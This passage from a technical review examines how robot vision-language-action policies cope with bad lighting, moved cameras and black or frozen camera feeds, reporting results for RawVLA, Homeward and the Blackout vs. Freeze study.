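| Low | 59.6 | 89.2 | 51.2 | 63.8 |
| Normal | 96.8 | 96.1 | 70.9 | 67.7 |
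| Too bright | 76.0 | 81.5 | 56.4 | 65.1 |
| Extremely bright | 21.8 | 66.7 | 38.4 | 63.2 |

On LIBERO, RawVLA recovered 80 percent of the success rate lost to low light, with almost no drop in success on clean images. Each LIBERO figure comes from 2,000 runs. The RoboTwin percentages are consistent with only about 127 runs per condition, although the paper describes 650, so the 3-point drop in RoboTwin success in normal light could easily be due to chance.

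LIBERO's simulator outputs only finished 8-bit images, and Liu and colleagues calculated the "raw" frames backwards from them. These frames contain no extra highlight detail, so some of the gain must come from better settings and noise reduction. A test in heavy haze supports this, because a version of RawVLA trained on ordinary RGB images with exactly that haze raised π0's success rate from 66.5 to 88.4 percent.

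The real-robot test used true 12-bit raw data from three cameras on a two-armed robot. In normal light, π0.5 succeeded in 76.5 percent of 200 runs with the fixed ISP and 75.0 percent with RawVLA. In low light, the fixed ISP produced almost black images and the robot never started to move, while with RawVLA it succeeded in 66.5 percent of runs. The baseline is weak because it did not lengthen the exposure in the dark, as many cameras do automatically.

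RawVLA processes 168 images per second, or about 6 milliseconds each, so it adds little delay. Its main restrictions are that the camera must provide raw data and the policy must tolerate small changes in appearance. With two world-action models on LIBERO, RawVLA raised average success by only 1.5 and 0.1 points, and both models still almost always failed in abnormal light.

### Redrawing the view from a moved camera

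Better exposure does not help when somebody has knocked the camera mount. Correcting the view then requires depth, because how far an object shifts in the image depends on its distance from the camera. If a camera with a focal length of 300 pixels moves 10 centimetres sideways, an object 1 metre away shifts by $300 \times 0.1/1 = 30$ pixels, but one 2 metres away shifts by only 15.

In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to rebuild the camera view on LIBERO-Plus. Using the true camera positions to warp the image as if the scene were flat lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in the Goal suite from 79.7 to 70.8 percent. Redrawing the image with the simulator's exact depth raised the rate to 90.4 percent.

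A deployed robot has no exact depth or camera position, so Homeward estimates them. The method needs one image from the training camera, that camera's position relative to the robot, and a geometric model of the robot. It needs no further training or calibration of the moved camera.

1. At the first replan, VGGT, a pretrained network that estimates geometry from images, receives the training-view image and the new image. It estimates the position, direction and focal length of both cameras, and the depth of each pixel.
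2. The program turns each pixel $x$ of the new image into a point in space, $p$, and then calculates where that point would appear in the training view, $x'$:

$$p = E_{\text{new}}^{-1}\!\left(d\, K_{\text{new}}^{-1}\, x\right), \qquad x' = \Pi\!\left(K_{\text{train}}\, E_{\text{train}}\, p\right)$$

3. When several points land on the same pixel, the program keeps the nearest. It fills the remaining gaps from the training-view image.
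4. It calculates the positions of the arm's moving parts from the joint angles, draws them from the training viewpoint and pastes them over the scene.

In the formulas, $d$ is the pixel's depth, the $K$ matrices describe the lenses, the $E$ matrices describe the camera positions and directions, and $\Pi$ projects a point onto the image. Later replans reuse the camera estimate and update only the depth.

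Mirage also drew the robot from its joint angles, but it required calibrated cameras. In Homeward, drawing the arm makes up for VGGT's reconstruction, which breaks the thin, moving arm into pieces. Without the drawn arm, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in the Goal suite was 72.8 percent, lower than with no remedy. With the drawn arm and a filter for unreliable depth at object edges, it was 91.4 percent. Drawing the robot's fixed base as well lowered the rate to 39.0 percent, because the base was drawn over parts of the table that should have hidden it.

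The next table covers all 1,599 camera variants in LIBERO-Plus. AnyCamVLA is a front-end whose view-generating network was fine-tuned on scenes from the benchmark. Here it received the true position of the moved camera. The last column shows Homeward's drawn arm combined with the simulator's exact geometry.

| Policy | Frozen (%) | Homeward (%) | AnyCamVLA (%) | Exact geometry and drawn arm (%) |
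|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 62.5 | 77.6 | 80.7 | 90.2 |
| π0.5 | 76.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 96.4 |
| π0 | 68.0 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA | 3.6 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 49.7 |

Better geometry would add little for π0.5 and π0. Retraining still works better when the new viewpoints resemble the training data. The retrained version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95.7 percent of these variants, and adding Homeward lowered this to 91.1 percent. But in five tests with other kinds of camera change, Homeward raised the retrained policy's success rate by 3 to 15 percentage points.

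A gate skips the redrawing when the camera appears not to have moved. It did so in more than 99 percent of clean runs, and the success rate stayed within half a percentage point of the frozen policy's. But the standard version of Homeward checks the camera only once. When the camera drifted during the task, π0.5 succeeded in 67.5 percent of runs without Homeward, 66.1 percent with the initial camera estimate, and 82.5 percent when Homeward re-estimated the camera at every replan.

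Homeward adds roughly 0.2 seconds per replan on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Lyu and colleagues tested a 0.25-second delay. When the robot stood still during the delay, success changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 points. When it kept moving and the policy received images and joint readings 0.25 seconds old, success with Homeward fell by 38 to 70 points, because the new chunk repeated motion the robot had already made. The frozen policies also lost 15 to 48 points under the same conditions. Running Homeward in the background would therefore require a policy that can compensate for delay.

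### Wrong depth, wrong pose and unseen surfaces

In the sideways example above, if VGGT puts the object at 1.1 metres instead of 1, the program shifts it by 27 pixels instead of 30. Policies differ in how well they tolerate such errors. With Homeward, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 50.3 percent of runs in the Object suite, while π0.5 succeeded in 93.9 percent. With exact geometry and the drawn arm, OpenVLA-OFT reached 94.9 percent.

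Errors in the camera's position can be much larger. In 53 Object variants, the camera had moved straight back to 1.5–2 times its original distance, and VGGT misplaced it by more than 20 centimetres. Homeward lowered π0.5's success rate on these variants from 100 to 67.9 percent. In one such case with OpenVLA-OFT, the estimate was off by 64 centimetres, so the objects appeared too small and too high next to an arm drawn at the correct size.

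A wrong camera position can also leave a distorted copy of the real arm beside the drawn one. In one group of runs, this lowered π0.5's success rate from 76.0 to 61.4 percent. Erasing the real arm first raised the rate to 88.4 percent. In LIBERO-Plus's Long suite, however, the same step lowered π0.5's success rate by 8.3 points because the misplaced mask also erased parts of nearby objects.

When the camera moves far around the table, it no longer shows the surfaces that the training camera would. After rotations of 60 and 68 degrees, the redrawn mugs were torn and partly filled in from the training-view image. This fill carries a risk similar to that of CRT's invented content, because it shows objects where they stood when that image was taken. The drawn arm can also cover an object that is in front of it. Lyu and colleagues tested Homeward only in simulation, where the robot model matches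 the image exactly. When they gave the drawn arm colour errors like those measured for a real robot, success fell by at most 8.8 points.

### When there is no current image

A broken cable or stalled program can leave the policy with a black image or the same outdated image at every replan. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated both faults in one camera at a time, using policies trained with and without joint readings (here the gripper's position, orientation and opening). The table gives success rates across 450 LIBERO runs, with the fault present from the start.

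| Policy | Joint readings | No fault (%) | Outside camera black (%) | Outside camera frozen (%) | Wrist camera black (%) | Wrist camera frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 93.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 | No | 94.4 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Yes | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | No | 97.1 | 34.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Freezing the wrist camera's image also caused more physical harm than blacking it out. In the Spatial suite, π0.5 pushed other objects aside in 42.7 percent of runs with a frozen image, compared with 5.3 percent with a black one. Contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second in 36 percent of runs with the frozen image and in none with the black one. This is likely because a frozen image never shows the gripper getting closer, so the policy keeps commanding the same approach.

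A frozen image is harder to recognise on its own than a completely black one because it is sharp, well lit and similar to the training images. It is also nearly correct at first. During the first 20 steps with a frozen wrist camera, the commanded directions almost matched those in normal runs, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1.00. By steps 50 to 79, the median similarity had fallen to between −0.10 and 0.07, so the directions were essentially unrelated.

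A program can detect a frozen image only by comparing images over time and looking for too little change. SALT's gate looks for unusually large changes, so it would give a frozen image a score of zero. Suh and colleagues' detector checks whether every pixel is black or the image exactly repeats the previous one. This works in simulation, but a covered real camera still produces some noise, and re-encoding a frozen image could change a few pixels.

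### What the other inputs can replace

Joint readings can partly replace a view of the robot. When Suh and colleagues hid the arm and the palm of the gripper from the outside camera, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7 percent of runs without joint readings and 63.3 percent with them. But joint readings do not show where the objects are. When the objects were hidden from the wrist camera, π0.5 succeeded in only 2.7 percent of runs, with or without joint readings, even though the outside camera still showed the objects.

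The outside camera's images evidently contain much of the missing information, but an ordinary policy has not learned to use it. Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 with the wrist image blacked out in 20 percent of examples. Its success rate rose from 20.7 to 73.3 percent when the wrist image was black, and from 0 to 30 percent when it was frozen. Without joint readings, success with a frozen wrist image stayed at zero.

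Training on old images helped much less. In one experiment, Suh and colleagues continued training a π0.5 policy for 4,000 updates and replaced one camera's image with an earlier one in 5.7 percent of examples. Success rose from 0 to 7.3 percent with a frozen outside camera and stayed at 0 with a frozen wrist camera. The small share of replaced images may be one reason. Another may be that an old image, unlike a black one, gives the policy no clear sign that it should rely on the other camera.

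Suh and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no retraining. When the detector finds a fault, the program replaces the policy's internal features for that camera with their average over normal images. This removes the outdated scene but does not attempt to rebuild the current one. With a frozen outside camera, π0.5's successes rose from 9 to 102 out of 150, but with a black wrist camera they rose only from 35 to 36. When the wrist camera went black around the time of the grasp, the replacement lowered successes from 115 to 76.

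On a real WidowX arm, π0.5 with joint readings put a block in a bowl in all ten runs without a camera fault, in nine runs with a black outside camera, and in five with a frozen one. It failed whenever the wrist camera was black or frozen. In two of the nine successful runs with a black outside camera, the robot also touched something it should not have.
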